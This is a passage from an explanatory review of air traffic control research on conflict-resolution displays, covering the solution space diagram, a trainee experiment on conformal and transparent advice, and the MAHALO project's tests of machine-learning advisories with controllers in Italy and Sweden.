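The basic diagram covers only heading and speed. In *Visualization of Pairwise Conflict Resolution for Air Traffic Control*, van Paassen (2013) notes that controllers in large, high-altitude sectors solve most crossing conflicts by giving the aircraft different altitudes. The diagram therefore leaves out the most common solution in the airspace where controllers might use it. It is still useful for climbing or descending aircraft. Controllers cannot be sure how fast these aircraft will change altitude, so they usually keep them horizontally separated from traffic at every level between their current and target altitudes.

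Capiot reviews several attempts to add altitude to the diagram. One of them cuts pieces off the triangle. If B is descending through A's altitude, velocities close to the tip would bring the aircraft together so slowly that B would leave that altitude before A arrived, so the software can remove the tip. Velocities far from the tip would bring A past B before B reached A's altitude, so the software can remove that part too. The remaining part depends on how soon B's pilot reacts and how fast B descends, and the software allows for both a quick and a slow response.

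Four people tested this version and had fewer losses of separation when the no-go zones were on the screen. But in heavy traffic, they found it harder to tell which aircraft were in conflict. They also needed an average of 15 inputs to clear an aircraft to its required exit conditions.

Another version adds a ring around the diagram to show which headings are blocked at each altitude. People with little experience said it reduced their workload. Experienced controllers barely used it and said it increased theirs, and the larger diagram sometimes covered traffic on the radar picture. Capiot's own solution put altitude on a separate display beside the radar. A first feasibility test suggested it could improve safety, but users needed more help to get aircraft out of the sector at the right altitude.

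The diagram also assumes that every aircraft will continue in a straight line at its present speed. If B is due to turn at a waypoint in two minutes, its triangle is based on a path B will not follow. The selected aircraft takes time to turn, so a heading at the edge of the no-go zone may not be safe by the time the aircraft finishes turning. Wrong position data would put the whole triangle in the wrong place, and researchers have used this weakness to test whether controllers notice bad advice.

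In busy airspace, the triangles overlap, and controllers may not be able to tell which aircraft produced which triangle, even when they can still find a gap. To help, Klomp's display highlights the aircraft when the controller points at its zone. *Design and Evaluation of a Visual Interface* reports a similar concern about a different constraint display, for merging traffic near Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. The professional controllers who helped develop it liked the tool but were concerned about clutter.

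### Showing pairs and whole routes

The diagram shows the options for one aircraft at a time, so it offers little help to a controller who wants to turn both aircraft slightly. In the example, A can avoid B with a 29-degree left turn, but the two aircraft can also get the same 5 miles of separation by each turning left about 14.5 degrees. With the ordinary diagram, the controller would have to solve part of the conflict with A and then select B to solve the rest. The diagram also doesn't draw attention to a conflict until the controller selects one of the aircraft.

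Van Paassen designed a display for two aircraft in conflict. It draws a circle 5 miles in diameter, centred on the point midway between them as they move. If both aircraft pass outside the circle on opposite sides, they will stay at least 5 miles apart. The display appears only when it predicts a loss of separation within five minutes, and grows with the severity of the conflict. Two boundaries show how much an aircraft would have to change its velocity to solve half the conflict or all of it, so the controller can split the manoeuvre between the two aircraft or give it to one.

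The drawback is that the controller no longer sees all the free headings. A turn that solves the conflict between A and B might create another with a third aircraft, and the display would not show this in advance. Van Paassen had built only a prototype and had not yet tested it with users.

The travel space representation deals with the assumption of straight flight by using the planned routes of all the aircraft. It shows where the controller can add one waypoint to an aircraft's route. The aircraft flies to that point and then to its original exit, speeding up enough to arrive on time, so its top speed limits the length of its detour.

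Suppose an aircraft is 60 miles from its exit and flying at 260 knots, with a top speed of 320. At top speed, it can cover 73.8 miles in the time it would take to fly straight to the exit at its current speed. The waypoints that would make its route exactly that long lie on an ellipse, with the aircraft and the exit as its focal points. Halfway between them, the ellipse extends 21.5 miles to either side of the direct route. The software marks in red every waypoint inside the ellipse that would bring the aircraft within 5 miles of other traffic at any time along the new route.

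Displays based on these ideas have reached working controllers. The Maastricht centre introduced its Lateral Obstacle and Resolution Display (LORD) in 2024, and Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026), in *Solution space path planning*, write that it uses the same concept as the solution space diagram. According to TU Delft (2024), the centre developed LORD from the university's research on ecological displays to help controllers make faster and more intuitive decisions.

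Zou and colleagues also acknowledge that such displays do not necessarily make traffic more efficient. Controllers can see every safe option and still often miss the best one, for example by choosing a longer detour than they need. To find better routes, the researchers built an algorithm that searches the same safe and unsafe areas and can combine several waypoints. In tests on a Dutch sector, its fastest version found a route in 3.2 milliseconds on average, quick enough for controllers to try out alternatives as they work. The software can draw the limits behind each route, but the researchers have not yet tested whether this helps controllers understand the routes.

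## First tests: advice drawn in a plainer or a richer diagram

Two early experiments by researchers at Delft University of Technology combined computer advice with a display of constraints and varied how much the display revealed. In the earlier one, *Effects of transparency on the acceptance of automated resolution advisories* (2014), Goritzlehner, Borst and colleagues recruited twelve aerospace students. They expected the students to accept more advice when the system revealed some of its inner workings, but found no overall effect of transparency on acceptance. Westin, a co-author, later wrote that in his group's work with inexperienced operators, showing the constraints had not changed their agreement ratings either.

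The effect of transparency varied significantly with conflict geometry, the way the two aircraft's paths meet. If transparency raises acceptance in one kind of conflict and lowers it in another, the average can stay the same. Transparency may help more when the safe options are hard to work out by eye. But this was an exploratory experiment with few participants, so the pattern could be due to chance. The researchers proposed a larger study with professional controllers.

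The next experiment was even smaller and used only one geometry, so it could not check that finding. But it varied conformance as well as transparency, which allowed a test of the substitution hypothesis.

### Nine trainees and one conflict

Westin and colleagues ran this experiment as part of MUFASA 2, which TU Delft dates from November 2014 to August 2015. The nine participants were Swedish trainees aged 24 to 29, all from the same class, who still had a year of on-the-job training to complete. They had trained to control traffic around airports, but the simulated sector was en route.

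The trainees used two versions of the solution space diagram: the full triangle and the plainer heading band. Both give access to the same information, but with the heading band trainees had to scroll through an aircraft's speeds, 10 knots at a time, to find what the triangle showed at once.

The sector was 80 nautical miles square and held about twenty aircraft at a time, all at the same altitude. The simulation ran at twice normal speed. Trainees had to steer stray aircraft to their exit points and keep all the traffic at least 5 miles apart. The researchers put two of the aircraft, both flying at 260 knots, on course to collide at a right angle in the centre of the sector. They chose a right angle because such a conflict has no obvious solution, and they positioned the other aircraft so that they blocked none of the options.

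In the first week, the trainees worked without advice and used only the heading band. They went through ten two-minute scenarios, four of which contained the same conflict. The researchers disguised the repeats in the same way as in the original MUFASA experiment and put other scenarios between them.

In the second week, three researchers looked for the most persistent pattern in each trainee's four solutions. If a trainee kept turning aircraft A behind B, the conformal advisory would be to do the same. The non-conformal advisory came from a trainee with a contrasting style, such as one who kept turning B behind A.

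In the third week, the trainees completed one session with each display, some starting with the heading band and others with the triangle. Each session contained the conflict twice, once with conformal advice and once with non-conformal advice. The advisory appeared in the diagram with a beep, and a window counted down from 30 seconds. Trainees had to rate their agreement with the advisory before they could accept or reject it.

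They believed that software had worked out the advice, and the researchers had told them it would always be safe, though not necessarily efficient. That assurance weakened the test of transparency, because checking that the advised heading is safe is one of the main reasons to study the diagram.

### What the trainees did with the advice

The trainees accepted 26 of the 36 advisories, or 72.2%, and the rate was the same with both displays. They accepted 77.8% of the conformal advice and 66.7% of the non-conformal advice. Westin and colleagues compared the four combinations using Cochran's Q, a test for repeated yes-or-no decisions, and found no significant difference (Q = 0.6, p = 0.896). Only one breakdown fits both these totals and this value of Q:

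| Advisories accepted | Heading band | Triangle | Both displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 14 of 18 |
| Non-conformal | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 12 of 18 |
| All advice | 13 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 26 of 36 |

Any other breakdown with the same totals would give a Q of at least 2.1.

The conformance gap was therefore 11 percentage points with each display, so the interaction was zero. The substitution hypothesis predicts a negative interaction. Westin concludes that greater transparency did not reduce the benefit of conformance, and rejects the hypothesis.

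There are too few data to support that conclusion. If one trainee had decided differently, the acceptance rate in that cell would have changed by 11 percentage points. If the decisions are treated as independent, the 95% margin of error on the interaction is about ±58 percentage points, so the result is compatible with strong substitution, strong exposure or neither.

The evidence for conformance is also weak, because the whole gap comes from two advisories out of 18. Its margin of error is about 29 points, so the true effect could be zero or larger than the 18 points in the original MUFASA experiment. Westin and colleagues call the gap much smaller than MUFASA's in their 2015 paper, but similar to earlier studies' findings in a 2016 article on the same trainees. Either description is defensible with so few decisions.

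Trainees agreed more with conformal advice when it was shown with the heading band, but more with non-conformal advice when it was shown with the triangle, and this last combination received the highest agreement ratings of all. Westin suggests that the triangle may have drawn their attention to good solutions they had not thought of. This is what one would hope for from transparency, but chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 95% of the time (p = 0.954).

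Response times did not fit the substitution hypothesis either. Westin had predicted that conformal advice would bring faster responses only with the heading band. Instead, trainees responded faster to conformal advice with the triangle than with the heading band, and more slowly to non-conformal advice (a median of 13.3 seconds versus 10.2). They may have spent the extra time reading the fuller diagram or considering an unfamiliar solution, but these differences were not significant.

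Acceptance may also have been too insensitive a measure to detect an effect of the display, because a better display can do little to increase acceptance when controllers already accept nearly everything. In a companion experiment, five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 advisories, and some said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. One said they "had no reason to distrust" the suggestions.

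### What they thought of the displays

The questionnaires showed clearer differences. Trainees marked a line between the two displays to show which one fitted each description better. On average, their answers leaned towards the triangle by 50% for helping them understand why the system had suggested a solution, 44% for giving a better overview of the options, and 46% for being more cluttered. When they rated each display separately, they found the triangle significantly more cluttered but significantly better for combining heading and speed changes.

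Their behaviour changed less than their opinions. They opened the diagram a median of 33 times with the triangle and 37 times with the heading band. They also used speed changes more with the triangle, mainly because of three trainees. Both differences narrowly missed significance. Nobody lost separation with either display.

The trainees' feeling that they understood the advice better is hard to interpret. The researchers did not test whether trainees could explain the advice correctly, and there was no software reasoning to discover, because every advisory came from a solution that a trainee had used two weeks earlier. Trainees who reported understanding why the system had suggested a turn had presumably worked out a plausible reason from the traffic. The triangle may well have made that easier, but a real algorithm might have a different reason for the same turn, and the controller could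 then be confidently wrong about how it works.

### Whose style was it?

The researchers had recorded each trainee's "own style" only with the heading band. A trainee who turned an aircraft when using the heading band might have slowed it down when using the triangle. The supposedly conformal advice to turn would then not have matched that trainee's preference.

Westin offers this as a partial explanation for the reversal in agreement. It would also have biased the test towards substitution. If some of the conformal advice no longer suited the trainees, the gap between the two kinds of advice would shrink with the triangle even if the display explained nothing. To avoid this, researchers would need to record each person's solutions with both displays and base the advice on the matching set.

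The advisories were also only approximate copies, because the researchers averaged the pattern they saw across the four attempts rather than replaying a single solution exactly. They could define that pattern by which aircraft the trainee turned, whether the trainee moved one aircraft or both, which aircraft passed behind the other, or whether the first aircraft the trainee moved went in front of the other or behind it. The same trainee could be consistent by one definition but not by another.

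Of the nine trainees and five experienced controllers, seven consistently solved the crossing by sending aircraft A behind B. When the researchers later asked how they would prefer to solve it, nobody chose that solution, and four said they would send B behind A. A system that copied their actions would therefore have given them advice that differed from their stated preferences.

### Showing the limits and explaining the choice

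Westin and colleagues suspect that the difference between the displays was too subtle. The heading band, taken from the original MUFASA experiment, already showed which headings were safe, so the study compared a fairly transparent display with a somewhat more transparent one. A stronger test would have included an opaque display that showed only the advised heading.

A more basic problem was that neither display explained why the system had recommended one solution over another. In *Ecological Approach to Increase Agent Transparency in Semi-Automated Air Traffic Control*, Berning (2021) contrasts domain transparency, which both displays provide, with agent transparency, which shows how the software arrived at its solution.

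The 20-mile crossing from the previous section illustrates the difference. Suppose the software advises turning A left by 47 degrees, which gives a CPA of 8 miles. The triangle shows that this turn is safe and that a 30-degree turn would be too, but not why the software advises the larger one. The software might be designed to keep a wide margin, or it might be able to choose only from a few fixed headings.

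Berning draws on research showing that people usually want contrastive explanations, which explain why one thing happened instead of another. For a controller, the alternative is often their own plan. The trade-off explanations described earlier are contrastive. Westin suggests that the system could also make its conformance explicit by telling controllers that it chose a turn because they usually solve such conflicts that way.

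How to explain the choice depends on how the software works. To find a new route, the algorithm Berning used divides the airspace into a grid, works out which cells the aircraft can reach safely, keeps only the routes that reach the exit in time, and ranks them. Operators can set it to prefer either the shortest route or the widest separation. Because it considers only a limited set of turning points, it can miss a better one that a controller can plainly see among the safe options.

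Berning added parts of the algorithm's decision process step by step to the travel space representation. One version started with the goal and worked down to the details, and the other started with the details. Ten people then answered questions about the algorithm's decisions. Seeing more of the process improved both their understanding of it and how well they thought they understood it. Starting from the goal worked better for questions about the algorithm's strategy, while starting from the details was more useful for predicting the reasons behind its decisions.

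This is better evidence of understanding than the trainees' ratings, because Berning could check the answers against a real algorithm. However, the participants studied still pictures of traffic without the time pressure of live control, and their answers do not show whether they would have accepted more of the algorithm's advice.

Studies in other fields, which Westin reviews, disagree on that point. Cramer and colleagues found that when an art recommender explained why it made its recommendations, people accepted more of them but did not trust it more. Sadler and colleagues found the opposite with airline pilots who acted as dispatchers and chose airports for diverted flights. When the system gave the chances of a successful diversion and the information behind its estimates, the pilots trusted it more but did not accept its recommendations more often.

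## MAHALO: three kinds of advice and three levels of explanation

The EU-funded MAHALO project, which ran from 2020 to 2022, fixed several weaknesses of the trainee experiment. Its researchers recruited working controllers, added a display that showed only the advised heading, and used real algorithms to generate some of the advice.

The team expected conformance and transparency to vary independently, and nicknamed the four combinations. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, call a system "perfect" if it does the right thing and the controller understands why, and "confusing" if it does the right thing for no clear reason. A system that does strange things is "peculiar" if the controller can see why and "stupid" if not. Transparency can replace conformance only if controllers accept peculiar advice about as readily as advice in their own style.

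### Advice from the group and from the individual

Every advisory recommended that the controller turn one of the two aircraft in a conflict. Each advisory came from a group model, a personal model or an optimised model.

The group model was a convolutional neural network, a type of machine-learning program that finds patterns in images. It learned from solutions the controllers had produced by hand. *Human-interpretable Input for Machine Learning in Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Nunes, Borst and colleagues, 2021) describes its design. For each solution, the network received a 128-by-64-pixel picture of the solution space diagram, rotated so that the aircraft's heading pointed up. The researchers cut off the bottom half of the diagram because it had not improved the predictions. The rest showed the no-go zone, the aircraft's speed range and current velocity, and the direction of its exit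 point. Three layers of small filters scanned the picture for local patterns, and two more layers combined these into a probability for each possible answer.

In the final version, the network had sixteen possible labels, eight for left turns and eight for right turns. On each side, one label covered turns of 1 to 10 degrees, and the other seven covered five degrees each, up to 45. If a controller turned aircraft A 15 degrees right, the network received one more example of a right turn of 11 to 15 degrees for A. The labels did not include CPA, so the network learned how far controllers turned aircraft but not how much separation they wanted. The CPA resulting from a turn it advised would be only a by-product.

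The researchers had also hoped to train a separate network for each controller. *Individual Prediction Modelling for Air Traffic Control using Supervised Learning* (Kloosterman, 2022) describes the earlier work they were building on. Van Rooijen and colleagues had trained personal networks that predicted people's solutions reasonably well, especially for people who solved conflicts consistently. But in MAHALO, each controller supplied only 36 solutions, and the personal networks were too unstable to use.

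Westin and colleagues therefore wrote the personal models by hand. They looked at each controller's six solutions to the same conflict and turned the most consistent pattern into an advisory. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, an interim abstract by Bonelli, Borst and colleagues, describes the personal advice as an exact replay of the controller's solution, as in MUFASA, but the final paper makes clear that it was not.

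A few controllers turned the same aircraft the same way every time and reached a similar CPA. Most varied in which aircraft they turned, in which direction and with what margin, so their "personal" advisory represented a habit they followed only some of the time. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the official summary of the project, acknowledges that an advisory turning only one aircraft cannot match the style of controllers who liked to turn both slightly.

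### The optimised model

The third model combined an algorithm that calculated the manoeuvre with a learning program that adjusted the algorithm's settings. It did not account for the controllers' habits.

The algorithm, called modified voltage potential (MVP), treats two aircraft in conflict like particles with the same electric charge, which push each other apart. Researchers originally adapted it for aircraft that keep themselves separated without a controller. Maas, Sunil and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Swarming on a Voltage Potential-Based Conflict Resolution Algorithm*, set out the calculation in three steps. The algorithm first extends both tracks in a straight line to find the closest point of approach. If the aircraft will be too close there, it finds the shortest displacement that would take one of them out of the other's protected zone. It then divides this displacement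 by the time left, which gives a change in velocity:

new velocity = current velocity + displacement / time to CPA

In the crossing from the section on the solution space diagram, A flies west and B flies north, both at 260 knots and 20 miles apart. If A were due to pass 2 miles ahead of B instead of colliding with it, the algorithm would have to move A's predicted position by another 3 miles to make the CPA 5 miles. It would lengthen this to about 3.1 miles, because A's new path is at a slight angle to the old one and would otherwise clip the edge of the protected zone. With 3.2 minutes left, A's velocity would have to change by about 57 knots towards the north-west, so A would speed up to about 303 knots and turn 8 degrees right.

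On the solution space diagram, the algorithm moves the tip of A's velocity arrow to the nearest edge of the no-go zone, which Hoekstra and Ellerbroek (2021), in *Aerial Robotics*, describe as the shortest way out. They add that when both aircraft use the algorithm, the geometry sends them in opposite directions, so they need not negotiate. MAHALO instead used the algorithm to advise a change of heading for one aircraft. All its conflicts also had a CPA of zero, so the two predicted positions coincided and the push had no direction. A program then needs an extra rule to choose a side.

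The learning program mainly adjusted two settings, the separation distance and the look-ahead time. The separation distance is the radius of the protected zone. Raising it from 5 to 8 miles in the example would roughly double the required change in A's velocity, to about 118 knots. The look-ahead time is how far into the future the algorithm searches for conflicts, and therefore how early it can act. Maas and colleagues used five minutes for conventional aircraft, while *eVTOL Aircraft Energy Overhead Estimation under Conflict Resolution in High-Density Airspaces* (2026) uses 90 seconds for small electric aircraft.

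The program chose these settings by Q-learning, in which an agent tries different actions in a simulation, receives a score for each result and keeps a running estimate of how good each action is in each situation. Here the actions were settings for the MVP algorithm, and the score penalised losses of separation and deviations from the planned route. Nunes and colleagues call the agent a "supervisor" of the algorithm and saw the combination as a compromise between fixed rules and pure learning. They had also developed a second agent to choose a heading directly from the diagram, but the optimised advice in the final experiment came from the supervisor.

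### What each display revealed

The controllers saw each kind of advice on three displays. T0 showed only a line from the aircraft in the advised direction. T1 added the solution space diagram, and T2 added a short text about the solution, including its target CPA.

| Display | What the controller could see | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| T0: line | Which aircraft to turn, and to what heading | The safe alternatives, the resulting CPA and the reason for the choice |
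| T1: line and diagram | Also the safe and unsafe headings and speeds, and whether the advised heading was close to the no-go zone | The CPA as a number, and the reason for the choice |
| T2: line, diagram and text | Also the CPA that the advisory was aiming for | Why that CPA, aircraft and direction were better than the alternatives |

The optimised advice for one of the Italian conflicts aimed for a CPA of 6.6 miles. With T0, a controller who usually leaves 9 miles would have had to estimate the margin from the angle of the line. With T1, the same controller could see that the heading was safe but fairly close to the limit. With T2, the controller could see the 6.6 miles, but not what the aircraft would gain from the smaller margin, such as a shorter detour.

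The researchers had planned to explain more. In 2020, Westin and colleagues proposed including the comparison with the controller's own preference. A year later, Nunes and colleagues still intended the text to compare solutions, for example by stating that one deviated less from the route than another. The final paper lists such comparisons as a next step for future systems.

Without that comparison, T2 is a weak test of whether an explanation can persuade controllers. It makes a difference in margins easy to notice but gives the controller no reason to accept that difference. If the exposure argument is right, such information would lower acceptance of non-conformal advice.

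The target CPA also came from a different source in each model. In the optimised model, it was a setting the learning program chose, so the text disclosed a real part of the calculation. In the group model, it was a by-product of the turn the network selected, and the network did not use it to select that turn. In the personal model, the researchers inferred it from the controller's earlier solutions, so there was no machine reasoning to disclose.

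Computer scientists often explain a neural network's output with a heatmap that marks which parts of an image most influenced it. Cocchioni and colleagues instead chose the solution space diagram, arguing that a controller may not need to understand a network as its developer does, and that the diagram puts the advice in the context of the conflict. The network also took its input from the diagram, and the team hoped that sharing it would give the controller and the software a common basis. But seeing the input does not show a controller how the network arrived at its advice, since two networks could recommend opposite turns from the same diagram.

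### From pre-test to advice

The controllers first solved conflicts by hand so that the researchers could record their preferences. They worked in SectorX, a simulator from TU Delft whose radar display and tools resembled those at the Maastricht centre. The sector was about 100 nautical miles across and held up to 22 aircraft, at altitudes between 29,000 and 41,000 feet. In each scenario, the researchers put two aircraft at the same altitude on course to collide, with a CPA of zero so that the traffic itself would not favour one solution.

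Each controller solved six scenarios six times each, for a total of 36 conflicts. Each scenario lasted two and a half minutes at twice normal speed. The sector was roughly octagonal, so the researchers could rotate it to disguise the repeats. Controllers could give heading or altitude instructions, which they sent by data link instead of radio.

Four to six weeks later, the same controllers returned for the main experiment, in which they supervised an automated agent instead of managing the traffic themselves. The agent accepted aircraft into the sector, cleared them to climb or descend, and handed them over. When it found the conflict, it issued a heading advisory, and the controller had to respond.

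The main experiment used two of the six conflicts, one with the aircraft meeting at an angle of 68 degrees and the other at 134 degrees. Each controller received all three kinds of advice on all three displays, which made nine combinations for each conflict and 18 runs in total. The researchers varied the order of the runs between controllers so that practice or boredom would not consistently favour one combination.

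Each controller served as their own comparison, so differences in general attitude to automation could not distort the results. But each controller made only one decision per combination in each conflict, which gave 18 decisions per combination in each conflict in the Italian analysis and 14 in the Swedish one. These are small numbers for detecting an interaction, although repeated measurements and finer scales help.

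The three kinds of advice could also differ in several ways at once, including which aircraft to turn, in which direction, by how much and when. If controllers preferred one kind, the researchers could not tell from that alone which difference mattered. For some controllers, the supposedly non-conformal optimised advisory resembled their personal one, so the experiment did not always contrast familiar advice with unfamiliar advice.

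### Recording the response

Earlier experiments had mostly forced a choice between accepting and rejecting. MAHALO recorded how much of the advice survived. Suppose the advisory is to turn aircraft B 15 degrees right:

| Response | What the controller does with the advisory |
|---|---|
| Accept | Turns B 15 degrees right |
| Nudge | Turns B right, but by a slightly different amount, such as 20 degrees |
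| Adjust | Turns B left instead |
| Change | Has B climb or descend instead of turning |
| Reject (Sweden only) | Dismisses the advisory, and can then give an instruction to A |

This acceptance scale was the first of seven measures. It ranks each response as a bigger departure from the advice than the one before, which is reasonable for a nudge and an adjustment but less clear for a change of altitude. Controllers often prefer to separate aircraft vertically, and the system never offered that option, so an altitude change might reflect a dislike of turns in general more than a dislike of that advisory.

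The simulator paused after the response, and the controller rated agreement with the advisory from 0 to 100. Two more ratings, from 1 to 6, covered whether the system had solved the conflict as the controller would have and whether the controller could understand why it had suggested that solution. The researchers could use the first to check whether advice they had labelled personal felt familiar to the controller. The second, like the trainees' questionnaires, measured only whether the controller felt they understood.

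Controllers rated their workload from 0 to 100 at the end of each run. The simulator recorded their response time in seconds and the difference between the CPA that the advisory aimed for and the one that the controller's final instruction achieved. This difference, called delta CPA, measures how much a modification changed the planned CPA. If an advisory aims for 6.6 miles and the controller's change raises the CPA to 8 miles, delta CPA is 1.4 miles.

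The project had set out to study trust, but trust was not among the seven. Bonelli and colleagues list it as a topic in a questionnaire that controllers filled in after the session. The questionnaire could therefore show what controllers thought of the system as a whole, but not how their trust changed from one advisory or display to the next.

### Differences between Italy and Sweden

The researchers ran the experiment first in Italy and then at the Malmö control centre in Sweden. They used the same procedure and the same two conflicts at both sites, but the advice and the available responses differed.

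| | Italy | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | December 2021 and January 2022 | March and April 2022 |
| Controllers in the final analysis | 18 | 14 |
| Average experience | 21.3 years | 16.5 years |
| Gap after the pre-test | Six weeks | Four weeks |
| Solutions used to train the group model | 720, all from Italy | 1,296, from both countries |
| Target CPA of optimised advice, 68-degree conflict | 6.6 miles | 10.7 miles |
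| Target CPA of optimised advice, 134-degree conflict | 7.7 miles | 10.5 miles |
| When optimised advice appeared | 20 seconds into the scenario | 96 to 114 seconds into the scenario |
| Reject button | No | Yes |

The Italian version had no reject button, so a controller who wanted to turn the other aircraft could not do so and had to accept or modify the advisory. This makes the Italian acceptance figures hard to compare with the Swedish ones or MUFASA's. Bonelli and colleagues reported midway through the project that outright rejection was rare in Italy, but according to the final paper, only the Swedish version allowed it.

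The group advice in Sweden was also based mostly on Italian controllers' solutions, which made up 720 of the 1,296 (56%). That could matter if controllers in the two countries had different habits, as those at different centres did in CORA's trials.

The optimised advice changed the most. Westin and colleagues gave the learning program different options for separation distance and look-ahead time in the two countries. In Italy, its advice came early, with a turn of around 15 degrees and a tighter margin than most of the personal models used. In Sweden, it came later than most personal advice and left a wider margin, about twice the legal minimum. A smaller turn would normally have kept the aircraft legally separated with a shorter detour, so the Swedish advice was presumably optimal only among the settings the researchers allowed.

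The delay may have mattered as much as the margin, because a controller has probably settled on a solution within a minute and a half. The researchers analysed the two countries separately.

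## MAHALO: what 32 controllers did with the advice

Thirty-four controllers took part in the main experiment. Westin and colleagues excluded two because of errors in their data and analysed the other 32, of whom 18 worked in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Other project documents give slightly different totals. Cocchioni and colleagues report 35 controllers in their abstract and 36 in their text, and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) also gives 36. The second group model learned from 1,296 solutions, which would be 36 from each of 36 controllers, so two people may have completed the pre-test and not returned for the main experiment.

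Controllers responded differently to the three kinds of advice, but their preference varied by conflict. Adding the diagram, with or without the text, made no significant difference on average.

### Which advice controllers preferred

The table gives the main differences in each conflict. The last column shows how many nautical miles, on average, controllers moved the CPA from the advised target.

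| Conflict | Agreement | What controllers generally did | Change to the CPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68 degrees | Higher for optimised advice than for personal or group advice | Took optimised advice as given and nudged the rest | Optimised 0.54, group 1.52, personal 1.62 |
| Italy, 134 degrees | No significant overall difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Sweden, 68 degrees | Higher for personal and optimised advice than for group advice | Took personal advice as given, often nudged optimised advice, and often nudged or adjusted group advice | Personal 0.70, group 1.45, optimised 2.02 |
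| Sweden, 134 degrees | Higher for personal and group advice than for optimised advice | Took personal and group advice as given, and often nudged or adjusted optimised advice | Larger for optimised advice than for the other two |

Personal advice, modelled on each controller's own solutions, never beat both of the other kinds in the same conflict. In Sweden it was always one of the two better-liked kinds, and the differences in agreement were clear (p ≤ .003). But in the Italian 68-degree conflict, controllers preferred advice that took no account of their habits to personal advice (p = .028).

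The evidence on acceptance is weaker. Acceptance differed somewhere among the nine combinations of advice and display in three of the four conflicts, but only two differences between pairs of combinations passed the researchers' stricter threshold of .006. Swedish controllers accepted optimised advice more readily than group advice in the 68-degree conflict when they saw only the line (p = .004), and did the reverse in the 134-degree conflict when they saw the text (p = .005). Neither result involves personal advice. The paper gives no acceptance percentages, so readers cannot compare the size of the effect with MUFASA's 75.0% and 56.6%.

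The controllers' ratings of how similar each advisory was to what they would have done help explain the order of preference. In the Italian 68-degree conflict, they rated the optimised advice as more similar to their own solution than the personal advice. In the Swedish 68-degree conflict, they rated personal and optimised advice as more similar than group advice, and in the Swedish 134-degree conflict, they rated personal and group advice as more similar than optimised advice. In all three conflicts, they agreed most with the advice they rated most similar to their own solution.

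The Italian result is therefore a poor example of controllers welcoming unfamiliar advice. The "personal" label was based on six solutions per controller, and these were often inconsistent. Advice with that label could easily differ from what the controller would do on a given day, while an early, modest turn from the optimised model might happen to match the controller's choice. However, controllers rated similarity and agreement together, immediately after responding. Those who liked an advisory may have been more inclined to say they would have done the same, so the ratings cannot establish that similarity caused the agreement.

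The two optimised models also differed so much that "optimised" means something different in each country. The Swedish advice came much later and aimed for a much wider margin than the Italian advice. Westin and colleagues suggest that such differences may explain why Italian controllers liked the optimised advice in one conflict and Swedish controllers disliked it in another.

This cannot be the whole explanation. Swedish controllers agreed with optimised advice significantly more than with group advice in one of their two conflicts and significantly less in the other, although the optimised advice came late both times and aimed for almost the same CPA (10.7 and 10.5 miles). Perhaps the software's choice of aircraft or the direction of the turn also mattered.

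In the 68-degree conflict, Swedish controllers seem to have liked the optimised manoeuvre but not its margin. They agreed with it significantly more than with group advice, yet changed its CPA by an average of about 2 miles, against 0.7 miles for personal advice. A controller could approve of turning that aircraft in that direction and still make the turn smaller to save distance. This is only a possible reading, because the pairwise differences in CPA change were not significant in this conflict.

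Conformance had two other effects, each in a single conflict. Swedish controllers responded faster to personal than to group advice in the 68-degree conflict (p = .003). In the Italian 134-degree conflict, workload ratings rose as the advice became less personal (p = .044), but the largest pairwise difference, between personal and optimised advice, was not significant (p = .072).

### What the extra information changed

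Four of the seven measures were continuous: agreement, workload, response time and the change to the CPA. Westin and colleagues tested the effects of conformance, transparency and their interaction on each of these measures, separately for each of the four conflicts. That makes 16 tests of each effect, and about one of the 16 would be significant by chance.

| Effect | Significant tests out of 16 |
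|---|---|
| Conformance | 8 |
| Transparency | 0 |
| Interaction between them | 1 |

The researchers expected controllers to respond more favourably when the display showed more information. They report a non-significant trend in the opposite direction, with acceptance and agreement in some cases highest when the display showed only the line.

These tests could have missed a moderate effect. With 18 controllers, a comparison of two displays has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is at least about 0.7 times the standard deviation of the controllers' individual differences, or about 0.8 times with 14 controllers. Repetition may also have reduced the measured differences between displays. Each controller saw the same conflict nine times, so one who had read that a certain turn would leave 6.6 miles of separation might remember this when the same turn was later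 shown only as a line.

For acceptance, similarity and understanding, the researchers used Friedman's test, which ranks each controller's responses to all nine combinations of advice and display and checks whether some combinations consistently rank higher than others. They did not test transparency separately, so a significant result could come from the kind of advice, the display or both. The paper reports follow-up comparisons only between different kinds of advice on the same display. The threshold of .006 fits this, because there are nine such comparisons and 5% divided by nine is about .006.

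The paper doesn't directly test whether controllers accepted the same advice more often with the text than with the line, which is the comparison that matters most for transparency. It reports no main effect on agreement, workload, response time or CPA changes, but for acceptance it only describes a trend.

If transparency makes controllers more likely to accept unfamiliar advice by helping them understand it, their understanding should improve first. In Sweden, controllers' own ratings showed no such improvement for the advice they found hardest to understand. In the 68-degree conflict, that seemed to be group advice. The middle half of the ratings ran from 3 to 6 on the six-point scale with only the line, and from 3 to 5.3 with the diagram or the text. In the 134-degree conflict, it was optimised advice, and the middle half ran from 3.8 to 6 with the line and from 3 to 5.3 with the text.

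Personal advice needed little explanation. With only the line shown, the middle half of the ratings ran from 5 to 6 in both Swedish conflicts. This fits the part of the substitution hypothesis that concerns conformal advice, since controllers could supply their own reason for a familiar turn. These results do not support the other part, that an explanation makes up for unfamiliarity. But the displays may have left out what controllers wanted to know, since the text gave the target CPA but not the reason the software chose that manoeuvre over theirs.

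The text may have been fuller than that. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025), whose second author belonged to the MAHALO team, describes it as covering the "when", "what", "how" and "why" of the automation's activities. If so, the lack of improvement in understanding is stronger evidence against this kind of explanation.

### The one significant interaction

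In the Italian 134-degree conflict, the effect of the display on agreement depended on the kind of advice (p = .011). As the display showed more, from the line alone to the full display with text, controllers agreed more with group advice and less with personal and optimised advice.

The result doesn't fit either theory well:

| Kind of advice | Substitution predicts | Exposure predicts | Agreement in this conflict |
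|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Little change, or a slight fall from clutter | A rise | Fell |
| Group | A rise, if it differs from the controller's own solution | A fall, if it differs | Rose |
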